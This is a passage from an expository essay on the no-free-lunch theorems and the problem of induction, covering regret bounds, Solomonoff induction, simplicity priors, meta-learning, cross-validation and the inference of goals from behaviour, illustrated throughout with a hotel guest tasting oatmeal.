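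Wolpert quotes a broader claim from a 2019 paper by Sterkenburg, that a method can be guaranteed to succeed "if any method is", and he has a good objection to it. On some sequences the weighted method does slightly worse than chance, so its opposite does slightly better. The guest could add that opposite method to her experts, but the enlarged method would have an opposite of its own. Including every possible method would leave her without a useful guarantee. For 1,000 mornings there are $2^{1000}$ possible series of predictions, and with that many experts the regret bound is 589 errors, which is worse than tossing a coin. But she can include about 485 million experts and still have a regret bound of only 100 errors, or 0.1 per morning.

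Schurz is therefore right that the guarantee holds in every possible world and needs no prior over targets, as long as "the best method" means the best of those available. But as Wolpert argues, the guarantee does not make meta-induction better than every other method, or better on the uniform average. He also claims that head-to-head distinctions give no reason to prefer one method under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory, which is less secure. Bayesian decision theory compares methods by their expected loss under a particular prior. The expected losses are equal under the uniform prior, which Wolpert says he does not advocate, but under many other priors one of the methods has a lower expected loss.

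They agree that combining methods can work in practice. Wolpert himself mentions stacking, which learns from data how to combine several predictors. In one study, stacking outperformed 203 other algorithms at predicting missing links in networks, without Bayesian assumptions about which algorithms were better.

The regret bound gives people a reason to follow methods that have worked in the past, even without expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. If any available method keeps working, they will do nearly as well as that method, and if none does, they lose little by having tried. The bound does not answer Hume by justifying that expectation, because it holds equally in a world where every expert does no better than chance.

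Regret bounds are consistent with premise 3 for yes-or-no predictions about unseen cases, since the guest still beats chance only on sequences that suit her method. Premise 4 says that only information held before the data lets anyone bring about a match on purpose, but the bounds show that this requires less of her than it seemed to. She does not have to know in advance which regularity holds, because she can learn it from the record if at least one of her experts can follow it. She does have to choose the experts before the first morning, and if she chooses poorly, she may do nearly as well as the best of them and still be wrong half the time.

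## Simplicity as a general-purpose prior

A learner who has to favour some regularities before seeing any data might hope to use a single prior for nearly every domain, so that she needs no knowledge specific to any of them. The usual candidate is a prior that favours simple targets, in the spirit of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. To use it everywhere, she needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the subject. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed one based on the length of computer programs.

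### Measuring simplicity by program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in a chosen programming language. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, compare a string of one million 1s, which a very short program can print, with a record of a million coin tosses. The record almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits, because the tosses follow no rule that a program could use. Listing a target's outputs in a fixed order of inputs turns the target into a string of bits too.

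Most strings are complex. There are fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so the share of $n$-bit strings with complexity at most $n-k$ is at most $2^{1-k}$. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string. The uniform average is therefore almost entirely an average over targets that no short program can produce, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

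Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Imagine a universal computer, which can run a program in any language once it has an interpreter for that language, and suppose that someone feeds it random bits by tossing a fair coin. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$:

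$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so strings with short programs get most of the weight. To predict the next bit after $x$, one compares $M(x1)$ with $M(x0)$. Some programs stop printing after $x$, so $M(x0) + M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. Lattimore and Hutter therefore rescale the two values to get ordinary probabilities.

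### The price of a prior in bits

The guest who gave "always 1" a prior probability of one in a million had a small-scale version of this kind of prior. One in a million is about $2^{-20}$, the weight of a 20-bit program. Her odds became even after about twenty tasty mornings.

The general rule uses log loss, which is $\log_2(1/P)$ bits when the predictor gave probability $P$ to the outcome that occurred. The loss is one bit per toss for a fair coin and almost zero for a confident correct prediction. Over a sequence, the losses add up to $\log_2(1/P)$, where $P$ is now the probability the predictor gave to the entire sequence.

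Suppose a prior mixes many predictors and gives predictor $\nu$ the weight $w$. The mixture then gives any sequence $x$ at least $w$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. Taking logarithms,

$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of } \nu \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

A predictor with a program of $\ell$ bits has a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$ in Solomonoff's mixture, so on any sequence, however long, the mixture's total log loss is at most about $\ell$ bits more than the predictor's.

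Ebtekar and colleagues state the corresponding result for random data. If a program can calculate the probabilities of the source that generates the data, predicting with those probabilities gives the lowest possible expected total log loss. The expected total for Solomonoff's predictor is at most about $K$ bits higher, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. If $K$ is 200, the excess averages at most about 0.2 bits per morning over 1,000 mornings, and 0.002 over 100,000.

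The value of prior information can therefore be measured in bits. If a cook's tip lets the guest put half her prior on a rule that would otherwise have taken 200 bits to describe, the bound on her loss falls from 200 bits to one, so the tip reduces her loss by up to 199 bits. Someone without the tip can still learn the rule, but will make worse predictions while learning it.

The bound does not grow with time, unlike the guest's regret bound for yes-or-no predictions from ten experts, which rose from 34 errors to 339 as the sequence got longer. Under log loss, mixing ten experts with equal weights gives a total regret of at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, however long the sequence. Log loss rewards hedging, so an uncertain predictor never has to commit to a single outcome.

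If a program of $\ell$ bits prints the sequence without randomness, the bound also limits errors. The predictor's total loss is at most about $\ell$ bits, and each outcome it gave a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to the loss. So it predicts the wrong outcome at most about $\ell$ times. Lattimore and Hutter note that the bound doesn't show when these errors will occur. That matters in classification, where a learner sees its training data and then gets no further feedback.

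### A free lunch in classification

Lattimore and Hutter first prove that a free lunch exists when targets follow the rescaled Solomonoff prior. In their setting, the inputs are all $n$-bit strings, the outputs are yes or no, and the learner sees the right output for all but $k$ inputs. If $n is large enough for the given $k$, some learner has an expected off-training-set error below one half.

If every training output was "yes", their learner predicts "yes" for the remaining inputs. Otherwise it gives a constant answer, chosen in advance, that is right at least half the time on average. As the number of inputs grows, the prior probability of "always yes" stays above a fixed positive number, because its program hardly gets longer. The probability of each target that is "yes" everywhere except at a few of the last $k$ inputs shrinks towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely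 weak". The advantage may be tiny, and the learner has to see almost every input first.

Their second theorem is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest target consistent with the training data, and it gives a bound for each target separately instead of an average over a prior. Let $n$ be the number of inputs, $\theta$ the share of them with known outputs, and $K$ the complexity of the target for a computer that already has the list of inputs. When $\theta$ is small, $n$ is large and the inputs are easy to list, the learner's error on the unseen inputs is at most roughly

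$$\frac{2K}{\theta n},$$

which is twice the length of the target's program divided by the number of training examples.

The theorem requires that the target be deterministic and that the choice of training inputs have no pattern, as if someone had tossed a biased coin for each input. The proof depends on these conditions. The learner's guess matches the target on every training input, so any input where the two differ was not in the training set. If they differed on many inputs, a short program could use the guess and the target to help describe which inputs were in the training set, but a patternless choice has no such short description.

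A learner that prefers simple targets can fail if its training inputs aren't chosen at random. In one example, the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the target is the first bit. If the training set consists of the eight inputs that begin with 0, every training output is 0, and the simplest consistent target is "always 0". The learner is then wrong on all eight remaining inputs. If the training inputs were chosen at random, it would probably find the right rule, at least in a larger version of the problem.

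The full bound also contains constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each. Suppose there are a million inputs, the outputs of a tenth of them are known, and the target has a 500-bit program. Even if the constants add up to 1,000 bits, the error is at most about 1.5 per cent. For eight bowls of oatmeal, the bound is far above 100 per cent, so the guest learns nothing from it.

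### Are real data and neural networks simple?

These results help only if the targets that occur have short programs. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by compressing the labels of real data sets. A trained classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method can use these probabilities to store the true labels in about as many bits as the classifier's total log loss. That number of bits plus the compressed size of the classifier is an upper limit on the complexity of the labels, given the inputs. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels drawn at random, the chance of saving 100 bits or more this way is at most $2^{-99}$, or about one in $10^{30}$.

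They did this for several data sets in table form, using small neural networks, and for two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using convolutional networks, which are designed for images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs in ten classes, so its labels take about 199,000 bits without compression. The labels of both image collections and of most of the tables were highly compressible. This rules out the uniform distribution for these data with near certainty, though few people would have defended it. Researchers also chose which data sets to share, and one that no method could learn is unlikely to become popular.

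A further experiment asked whether a network's preference for simplicity extends beyond the data it was designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and gave the images to convolutional networks. Such tables have no spatial structure for the networks to exploit. They then calculated how badly each trained network could do on new data, using the bound

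$$\text{risk} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for $n$ independent examples and a classifier that compresses to $K$ bits. With 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, a classifier of 1,000 bits can have a risk at most 8 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits the margin is 26 points. In the experiment, the bounds accounted for most of the networks' measured performance on new data.

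They also tested GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on number sequences generated by expressions in a small arithmetic language. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest expression that produced it. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Untrained language models with random weights also gave higher probability to simpler sequences.

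Later work has found similar biases in other networks. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues set the weights of fully connected networks at random and recorded which yes-or-no functions the networks computed. Functions that a standard compression program could shorten came up exponentially more often. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that wide networks with random weights disproportionately often compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute.

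It is less clear whether such a preference explains why networks predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, discuss networks that fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Classical learning theory has theorems that favour simple *classes* of rules, meaning classes too limited to fit every possible set of labels. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the single rule the network learns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with good predictions. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

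The bound above would hold equally well if someone had assigned the shortest codes to bizarre classifiers, provided they did so before seeing the data. It is therefore not a counterexample, even though it gives each classifier its own margin. Classifiers with short codes have small margins because only a few classifiers can have short codes. The bound doesn't guarantee that one of those few will fit the data. Goldblum and colleagues found that some did, which is an empirical fact about their data sets.

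### Two rules for three points

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data and neural networks both tend toward low complexity, but they ask what that complexity is relative to and why anyone should favour low complexity. In their example, an unknown function on the numbers from 0 to 18 has three known values, and both $x$ and the cubic $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fit them. About 288 quintillion functions do so, and equal numbers of them take each of the 19 possible values at 0.

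The table shows why it isn't enough to reply that the cubic is more likely to overfit because it comes from a larger family.

| Family of rules | Size | Members that fit the three points | Their values at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All polynomials up to cubics | 130,321 | 19 | each value from 0 to 18 once |
| Straight lines, $a_1x + a_0$ | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| Cubics of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ | 361 | 1 | 9 |

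The last two families are the same size, so learning theory gives the same protection against overfitting for both. One might object that someone could choose the special cubics only by looking at the data first. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that this explains how that person found the family, not why a reader should prefer the straight lines. Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't help in general either, because it fails badly on the rule that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which is also easy to describe.

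They replace absolute simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the predictor can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. Similarly, a predictor could settle on $x$ after the first observation, but it has no short way to pick out the cubic until it has seen all three. Writing down the cubic's last three coefficients takes about 12.7 bits, as much as writing down the three outputs it is supposed to explain.

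### What a rival already knows

Formally, the vantage point is a file $q$ that the universal computer can read while it runs random programs. $M^q$ is the Solomonoff prior on that computer. Let $p$ be the code of a rival predictor, and let $M^{p,q}$ be the prior on a computer that can also read the rival's code. The information that $p$ contains about the data $x$, beyond what is in $q$, is

$$I^q(p : x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

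the number of bits that access to the rival's code would save in predicting $x$. Theorem 3 of the paper is that, for every $x$, $p$ and $q$,

$$\text{loss of } M^q - \text{loss of the rival} \;\le\; I^q(p : x) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the universal computer.

A computer that can read $p$ can run the rival, so its prior does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Letting it read $q$ too worsens its prior by at most another constant. The rival's lead over $M^q$ is therefore no larger, up to a constant, than the improvement $M^q$ would get from access to $p$.

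Suppose a rival predictor's code contains the results of the next 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The rival predicts them with no loss, while $M^q$ loses about 1,000 bits, which is about as much information as the rival's code contains about the tosses. Another rival's code might contain a million random bits unrelated to the data. The bound based on program length would allow this rival a lead of a million bits, but the new bound allows it hardly any. A companion theorem shows that a short program, even with a supply of random bits, cannot on average create much more information about the data than its own length. An engineer can therefore write a much better predictor only by using information that $M^q$ lacks or by being lucky.

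The theorem only compares predictors with one another, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that $M^q$ may still predict inaccurately. The result also depends on log loss. If $M^q$ has to make yes-or-no predictions, it is wrong every time on some sequence where either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time. No program can print that sequence, even with access to $q$, so Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would arise naturally.

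Ebtekar and colleagues' suggestions about current AI systems go well beyond these theorems, none of which is about neural networks. Their abstract cites evidence that frontier systems "roughly approximate" the ideal, though they call this evidence preliminary in the paper itself. It includes the random wide networks, language models that seem to do something like Bayesian inference on the text they are given, and a network that Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference for narrow networks extends to short programs in general, and how practical training methods affect that preference.

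### Which language, and for how long

Program length depends on the programming language. In a language with a single command for the cubic, $g(x)$, the cubic has the shorter program, and the straight line must be written as $g(x) - (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply that an interpreter written in one universal language can run programs written in any other, so switching languages changes a string's complexity by at most the interpreter's length. But a 100-bit interpreter can change a prior probability by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Sterkenburg adds that the guarantee applies only to two languages fixed in advance. For any given string, someone can choose two languages in which its complexities differ by as much as they like.

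Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Leike and Hutter that Solomonoff priors can take any form on sequences of a fixed finite length. One of them is uniform over the 256 oatmeal targets, so a guest who uses it learns nothing from six bowls about the other two. Another could be uniform over the first forty mornings, or the first million, so that the guest would start learning only afterwards. The long-run guarantees still hold for these priors, since the delay adds only a finite number of bits to the total loss.

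Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the language problem by putting every language available to the predictor into $q$. Choosing one of them then takes only a short pointer, so the predictor can't do much worse than rivals written in those languages. This doesn't show that those languages suit the world better than others do. Two people with different files may also make different predictions from the same short record.

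Solomonoff's predictor is also incomputable. To calculate $M(x)$, one would have to know which programs will ever print $x$, and no program can decide this in every case. Running more programs for longer gives better estimates of $M(x)$, but nobody can tell how close the resulting predictions are to the ideal. Putnam's argument shows that a computable substitute can't have the same guarantee. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The program's output is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

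Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff induction does not deliver a universal method of prediction, and he doubts that it supports Occam's razor. Giving positive weight to every member of a broad class of predictors, under any computable assignment of weights, yields the same family of predictors as Solomonoff's definition, without reference to program length. These predictors succeed in the long run because they leave out no computable pattern, and it isn't clear to him what simplicity adds. He thinks the theory's practical advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He is equally sceptical that AI systems are approaching the ideal, because any computable method already counts as an approximation relative to some universal computer.

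His criticism is strongest against the claim that the theory identifies one correct prior. It does not undermine the penalty in bits, because that holds for any weights fixed in advance. But the theory does not determine which patterns should have small penalties, and with limited data that choice decides the predictions.

### Information, assumption or neither

Whether simplicity counts as prior information depends on what someone uses it for. If she only wants to limit her regret, she can favour short programs without knowing or assuming that the targets are simple, because the regret bound holds for every sequence. She is choosing which predictors to keep up with and how many bits of regret she will accept relative to each, much as the guest did when she chose her experts.

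If she expects to predict *well*, she has to assume that the target, or something close to it, has a short program in her language. This is a substantial assumption on any data set of ordinary size. It becomes prior information only if she has good reason to believe it. The compression experiments give her such a reason for data sets like those Goldblum and colleagues studied. She still has to generalise from those to new ones, though, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a record of past problems cannot supply the first inductive bias.

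Background information doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose $q$ contains a record of a million tasty mornings. However long the record is, $M^q$ still gives a bad first morning a probability above some fixed positive number, because it has to keep up with rivals that predict only the new mornings. If the same mornings are instead data to predict, the probability that the next one is bad shrinks towards zero as the record grows. The predictor can read the same record in both cases, but it has to give a high probability to the pattern continuing only when the record is part of the data to predict.

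A general-purpose prior can therefore replace domain knowledge when there is enough data. A difference of a few hundred bits from the choice of programming language matters little with 100,000 training examples. But if the guest has tasted only eight bowls of oatmeal, that choice affects her conclusions more than the tastings do, so she would do better to get domain knowledge from the cook.

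## Where a justified prior could come from

The argument's fourth premise is that people can bring about a match on purpose only by using information they had before the data. Anyone who relies on this premise has to explain where that information comes from. The obvious source is past experience. A guest who has eaten oatmeal in many hotels may have learned that hot bowls tend to be good, and she can use this in the next hotel. But she learned it from data, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to that learning too.

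### Learning from earlier problems

Using earlier problems to decide how to approach new ones is called meta-learning. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch result for it. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, so that each has $k^n$ possible targets. The learner has solved the first $m$ problems and knows their targets completely. Then $k^{(N-m)n}$ sequences of targets agree with what it knows, and each of the $k^n$ candidates for the next target appears in exactly

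$$k^{(N-m-1)n}$$

of them. To prove this, one gives every possible target a number. A sequence of problems is then a single function, which takes a position in the sequence to the number of the target there. The learner has seen the first $m$ values of this function, and the counting argument for unseen inputs covers the rest.

Suppose the guest will visit twelve hotels. In the first nine she tried all eight bowls, and each time the target was "tasty exactly when hot". About 16.8 million sequences of targets fit what she has seen. The tenth hotel has the same target in 65,536 of them and the exact reverse in another 65,536. If she tries six bowls in the tenth hotel, four candidates remain for its target, and each still appears in 65,536 sequences.

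The corollary supports Ebtekar and colleagues' conclusion that past experience "cannot serve as a root justification" for an inductive bias. They also write that we can learn nothing about the next problem from past ones, but this is true only for someone who gives all sequences of problems equal weight. The guest has no more reason to do that for sequences of hotels than for the bowls in one hotel. Suppose she gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that all hotels share a target, without specifying which, and keeps the uniform prior for the rest. Each hotel that repeats the first one's target multiplies the odds on this hypothesis by 256. After four identical hotels the odds are about 17 to 1 in its favour, and after five about 4,300 to 1. She can therefore learn a great deal from earlier hotels, but only because she gave some probability to their being alike before she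 visited any.

### Evolution as a learner

People are also born with dispositions shaped by natural selection, so evolution may have supplied the starting bias. Ebtekar and colleagues treat evolution as a model of learning from true ignorance, since early microbes could not have known much.

In the toy model, each creature's genes fix one function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. All creatures face one shared input per day, and only those whose output equals it survive. The population is infinite and varied enough from the start that the model needs no mutations. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. The question is whether the survivors do better than chance on a new input on the fourth day.

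If the population starts with all functions in equal shares, the survivors do no better than chance on new inputs. One creature in 19 survives each day, including the fourth. The survivors of the first three days all answer 4, 8 and 11 correctly, but equal numbers of them give each possible answer to any other input. Selection here is mathematically the same as Bayesian updating, with the starting population as the prior and the survivors as the posterior. Selection does produce memory, since every survivor would pass if the input 4 came up again.

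If we add one creature in a million that always outputs its input, and every day brings a new input, the survival rate is 5.9 per cent on the fourth day, against 5.3 per cent by chance. It rises to 73 per cent on the sixth day and 99.9 per cent on the eighth. But a non-uniform start does not guarantee survival above chance. If the added creatures instead compute $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, they pass the first three tests and all die on the fourth day, when the survival rate falls slightly below chance.

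Ebtekar and colleagues think that functions were not all equally likely at life's starting point. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even before life began, so functions that small circuits can compute would have come up more often. If that is right, evolution got its first bias from chemistry. No creature learned this bias or had grounds for it, so its match with the world did not depend on prior information. This origin may explain why organisms learn well, but it can't ultimately justify induction, because scientists used induction to learn about chemistry.

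### The regress

The guest expects hot bowls to be good in this hotel because they were good in others. She expects hotels to resemble each other because restaurants did, and so on. If every piece of prior information needs both earlier data and earlier prior information to justify it, there can be no first piece. By this strict standard, nobody has any prior information, and premise 4 implies that nobody has ever produced a match on purpose.

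One response is to stop at a basic assumption that nobody learned. Wolpert's candidate is one he considers central to scientific method. Scientists assume that if one of their theories best predicts new experiments, which weren't used to construct any of the theories, it will probably also best predict later ones. Giraud-Carrier and Provost's "weak assumption", that problems do not come from a uniform distribution, is more general but isn't enough to choose a learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also report a strong assumption, that people know the distribution, explicitly or implicitly, to a useful approximation. They find it highly implausible that anyone who uses a learning method depends on such a general belief.

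Ebtekar and colleagues end their justification with a preference for accessible predictors, which is more modest because they promise low regret, not accurate predictions. Ending with an assumption about the world is harder to defend, because someone else can end with the opposite assumption and neither person can give the other a reason to switch.

### Local assumptions

A second response is to deny that all inductive inferences depend on the same assumption. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, the philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of a logical slip. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. The guest's inference about the last two bowls may depend on a belief that temperature affects oats, while a doctor's inference about a drug depends on beliefs about the body. Neither inference requires assuming that nature as a whole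 is uniform.

Samir Okasha makes a parallel point about rules. He says Hume's argument assumes that people reason inductively by universal rules, and that it fails without this assumption. John Norton also thinks the local view blocks the sceptic's argument. But Sober stressed that local assumptions need justification too. If each is justified by another induction with its own assumptions, Hume's circle becomes a regress. Okasha finds this "somehow less problematic" than resting all inductive reasoning on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter.

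They do think the local view is closer to how people enquire. The guest can ask the cook whether temperature matters, but she has nobody to ask whether nature is uniform. Not everyone accepts even this. Marc Lange has pointed to episodes in the history of science in which researchers generalised with very little theory to guide them.

The meta-learning corollary limits the local view because we can treat all of a person's inferences, about oats, drugs and everything else, as one long sequence of problems. Any one of her assumptions may come from experience, but they cannot all come from experience alone.

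### The model as a second input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a third response, based on what a learning method takes as input. In the theorems, a learner takes in data and returns predictions. Many standard methods also need another input, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. For example, a method that picks the rule with the fewest errors needs a list of rules to choose from, and Bayesian updating needs a prior. The model contains the user's assumptions about the problem, so the method itself can be general even if all assumptions are local. Okasha similarly accepts Bayesian updating because it specifies how people should revise their opinions, but not which opinions they should start with.

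A method of this kind can be justified relative to its model by a proof that it does well compared with what the model allows. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains how this justification depends on the model's size. A class of rules "shatters" a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them. The class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. If this dimension is finite, then with enough independent examples, the rule that makes the fewest errors on them will probably be almost as good as the best rule in the class, whatever distribution the examples come from.

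The class of all 256 oatmeal rules shatters all eight bowls, so its VC dimension is 8. Whatever results the guest gets, some rule in the class fits them, so her six results don't determine the other two. Suppose instead she considers only four rules: "always tasty", "always bad", "tasty exactly when hot" and "tasty exactly when cold". This class shatters a pair of one hot and one cold bowl but no set of three, so its VC dimension is 2. Her six results now rule out all but "tasty exactly when hot".

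Sterkenburg concludes that people who want strong guarantees have a reason to express their assumptions as a simple class of rules. But the guarantee only covers how well the chosen rule does compared with others in the class. If bowls are tasty exactly when hot and dull, even the best of the four rules is wrong about two of the eight bowls. So the guest should shorten her list only as far as her knowledge of oats allows. Sterkenburg places this view in a tradition of philosophers who give up on absolute justification and ask how people can proceed rationally from their current beliefs.

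### Cross-validation and its opposite

Cross-validation is a good test of this response because, by Wolpert's theorems, it performs the same as anti-cross-validation on the uniform average. In Wolpert's example against Schurz, both methods choose between a "majority" learner, which predicts the more common training output, and an "anti-majority" learner, which predicts the less common one. He inferred that some prior must favour anti-cross-validation, but did not say which.

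With eight bowls, we can calculate such a prior directly. Suppose the guest tries six bowls at random, holds back each of the six in turn to compare the two learners, and breaks ties by tossing a coin. The table gives the expected error on the two bowls the guest has not tried.

| Tasty bowls among the eight | Number of targets | Cross-validation | Anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
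| 1 or 7 | 16 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 55% | 45% |
| 4 | 70 | 71% | 29% |

Averaged over all 256 targets, both methods have an error of one half. Cross-validation has the lower error under any prior limited to the first three rows, and anti-cross-validation does under any prior limited to the last two. In the last row, if the guest has tried four tasty bowls and two bad ones, both remaining bowls must be bad, but cross-validation picks the majority learner, which predicts that both are tasty. A split of four against two, in either direction, happens with probability 3/7. Otherwise she has tried three of each, and both methods have an error of one half.

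Even so, Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that cross-validation has the better justification. They analyse a simple version in which $m$ learners train on half of $n$ examples, and the user keeps the learner that makes the fewest errors on the other half. The expected i.i.d. risk is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

above that of the best of the $m$ learners, whatever the distribution. With 10,000 examples and a million learners, the margin is less than 0.04. Like picking the rule with the most errors, anti-cross-validation comes equally close to the *worst* option, so it can win only by a little.

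Anti-cross-validation's large wins in the table depend on there being so few bowls that trying six noticeably changes the mix of those left. Suppose instead that there are a million kinds of bowl, half of them tasty, and the guest finds 516 tasty ones among 1,000. Then 49.998 per cent of the rest are tasty, so anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation by only about 0.003 percentage points. If all million kinds are tasty, it loses by 100 points.

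A guest who believes that at least one of her learners is good therefore has a reason to use cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say they cannot imagine a condition that would give an interesting guarantee for anti-cross-validation. A guest who knew that exactly four of eight bowls were tasty would not need anti-cross-validation, because she could count which kinds were left.

They also consider the objection that methods like these have their own bias, whatever the model, because the methods assume that the evidence so far is not misleading. They reply that the learning problem already includes this assumption, since it specifies that all cases come independently from the same distribution. Under that condition, trusting the record is provably better than reversing it. The reply works if the guest can choose her bowls at random from those she will meet later. But she can't draw next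 year's hotels at random, so to generalise to them she has to defend the assumption herself.

### Who has to justify the model

One objection is that this only moves the question to the choice of model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that fully justifying a learner's conclusions requires justifying its model, and that the regress threatens here too. They reply that tracing the model's assumptions back soon leads to beliefs that did not come from a machine-learning method. Justifying those beliefs is the ordinary problem of induction, which the no-free-lunch theorems have not made any deeper.

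This is a good answer to someone who claims that cross-validation and its opposite are equally unjustified, but it doesn't help a user who has no grounds for her list of rules. The programmer who designed the method is responsible for showing that it makes good use of any list, while the user is responsible for justifying the list she gave it.

That separation is harder to make when nobody has stated the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this difficulty in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Such a network can represent almost any function, so a user can infer little about its bias from the set of functions it could compute. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find particular solutions among the many that fit the data perfectly. The user has to identify this bias before giving reasons for it.

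### When earlier data count as prior information

The guest's 72 results from the first nine hotels count as prior information only because her problem is the tenth hotel alone. If her problem is all ten hotels, those results are data, and her prior contains only what she believed before the first hotel, including how similar she expected hotels to be. Bayesian updating gives the same predictions for the last two bowls either way.

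Prior information can also arrive after some of the data and be just as useful. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that experimental scientists often cannot write down a prior and instead supply their bias gradually, through the hypotheses they choose to test. Testing cannot replace that choice. If a researcher draws rules at random from all those that fit the data until one passes a further test, that rule is still no better than chance on the inputs she hasn't tested. The reason for favouring a hypothesis has to come from something other than the data in hand.

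*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) puts the starting point much further back, treating science, culture and biological evolution as a single learning system in which earlier learning forms the biases of later learners. In that system, almost everything people call prior information comes from earlier data. The rest is bias that nobody learned, such as the bias early chemistry may have given evolution, and unlearned bias is not justified knowledge.

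Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a single problem, where someone deliberately seeking a match needs reasons from outside the problem's data. It cannot be true of all learning, because the first match must have come about without relying on anyone's knowledge. Prior information is what people have concluded from earlier data using biases they already had. The guest's nine hotels can justify her expectations about the tenth to anyone who gives some weight to hotels being alike, but to no one else.

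## Why behaviour alone does not fix an agent's goals

So far the unknown has been a rule whose outputs people can check, such as which bowls are tasty. Nobody can check a goal this way. The cook sees the guest eat her oatmeal, but he has to infer whether she wants it.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. It then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time. An inverse method starts with the policy and tries to infer which reward function the agent is pursuing.

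### Rescaled rewards and too few environments

Many reward functions can fit the same policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless cases from the others. If four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent makes the same choices in every environment as it would with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets differ only in their units, like dollars and cents. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

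The more serious ambiguity comes from watching an agent in too few environments. A hotel guest who always sits by the kitchen may like the table, or she may put up with it because the oatmeal arrives hot. If the hotel starts serving from the other end of the room, where she sits next will show which. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to outcomes needs only a small number of environments to remove this ambiguity.

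The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment. Under this assumption, we would conclude that a guest who mistakes salt for sugar every morning wants salt.

### Planner and reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$. The planner, which contains all of the person's skill and biases, turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

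Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

The smallest example has one situation and two actions. The guest has a bowl in front of her and can eat it or leave it, and she eats it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, and here they are:

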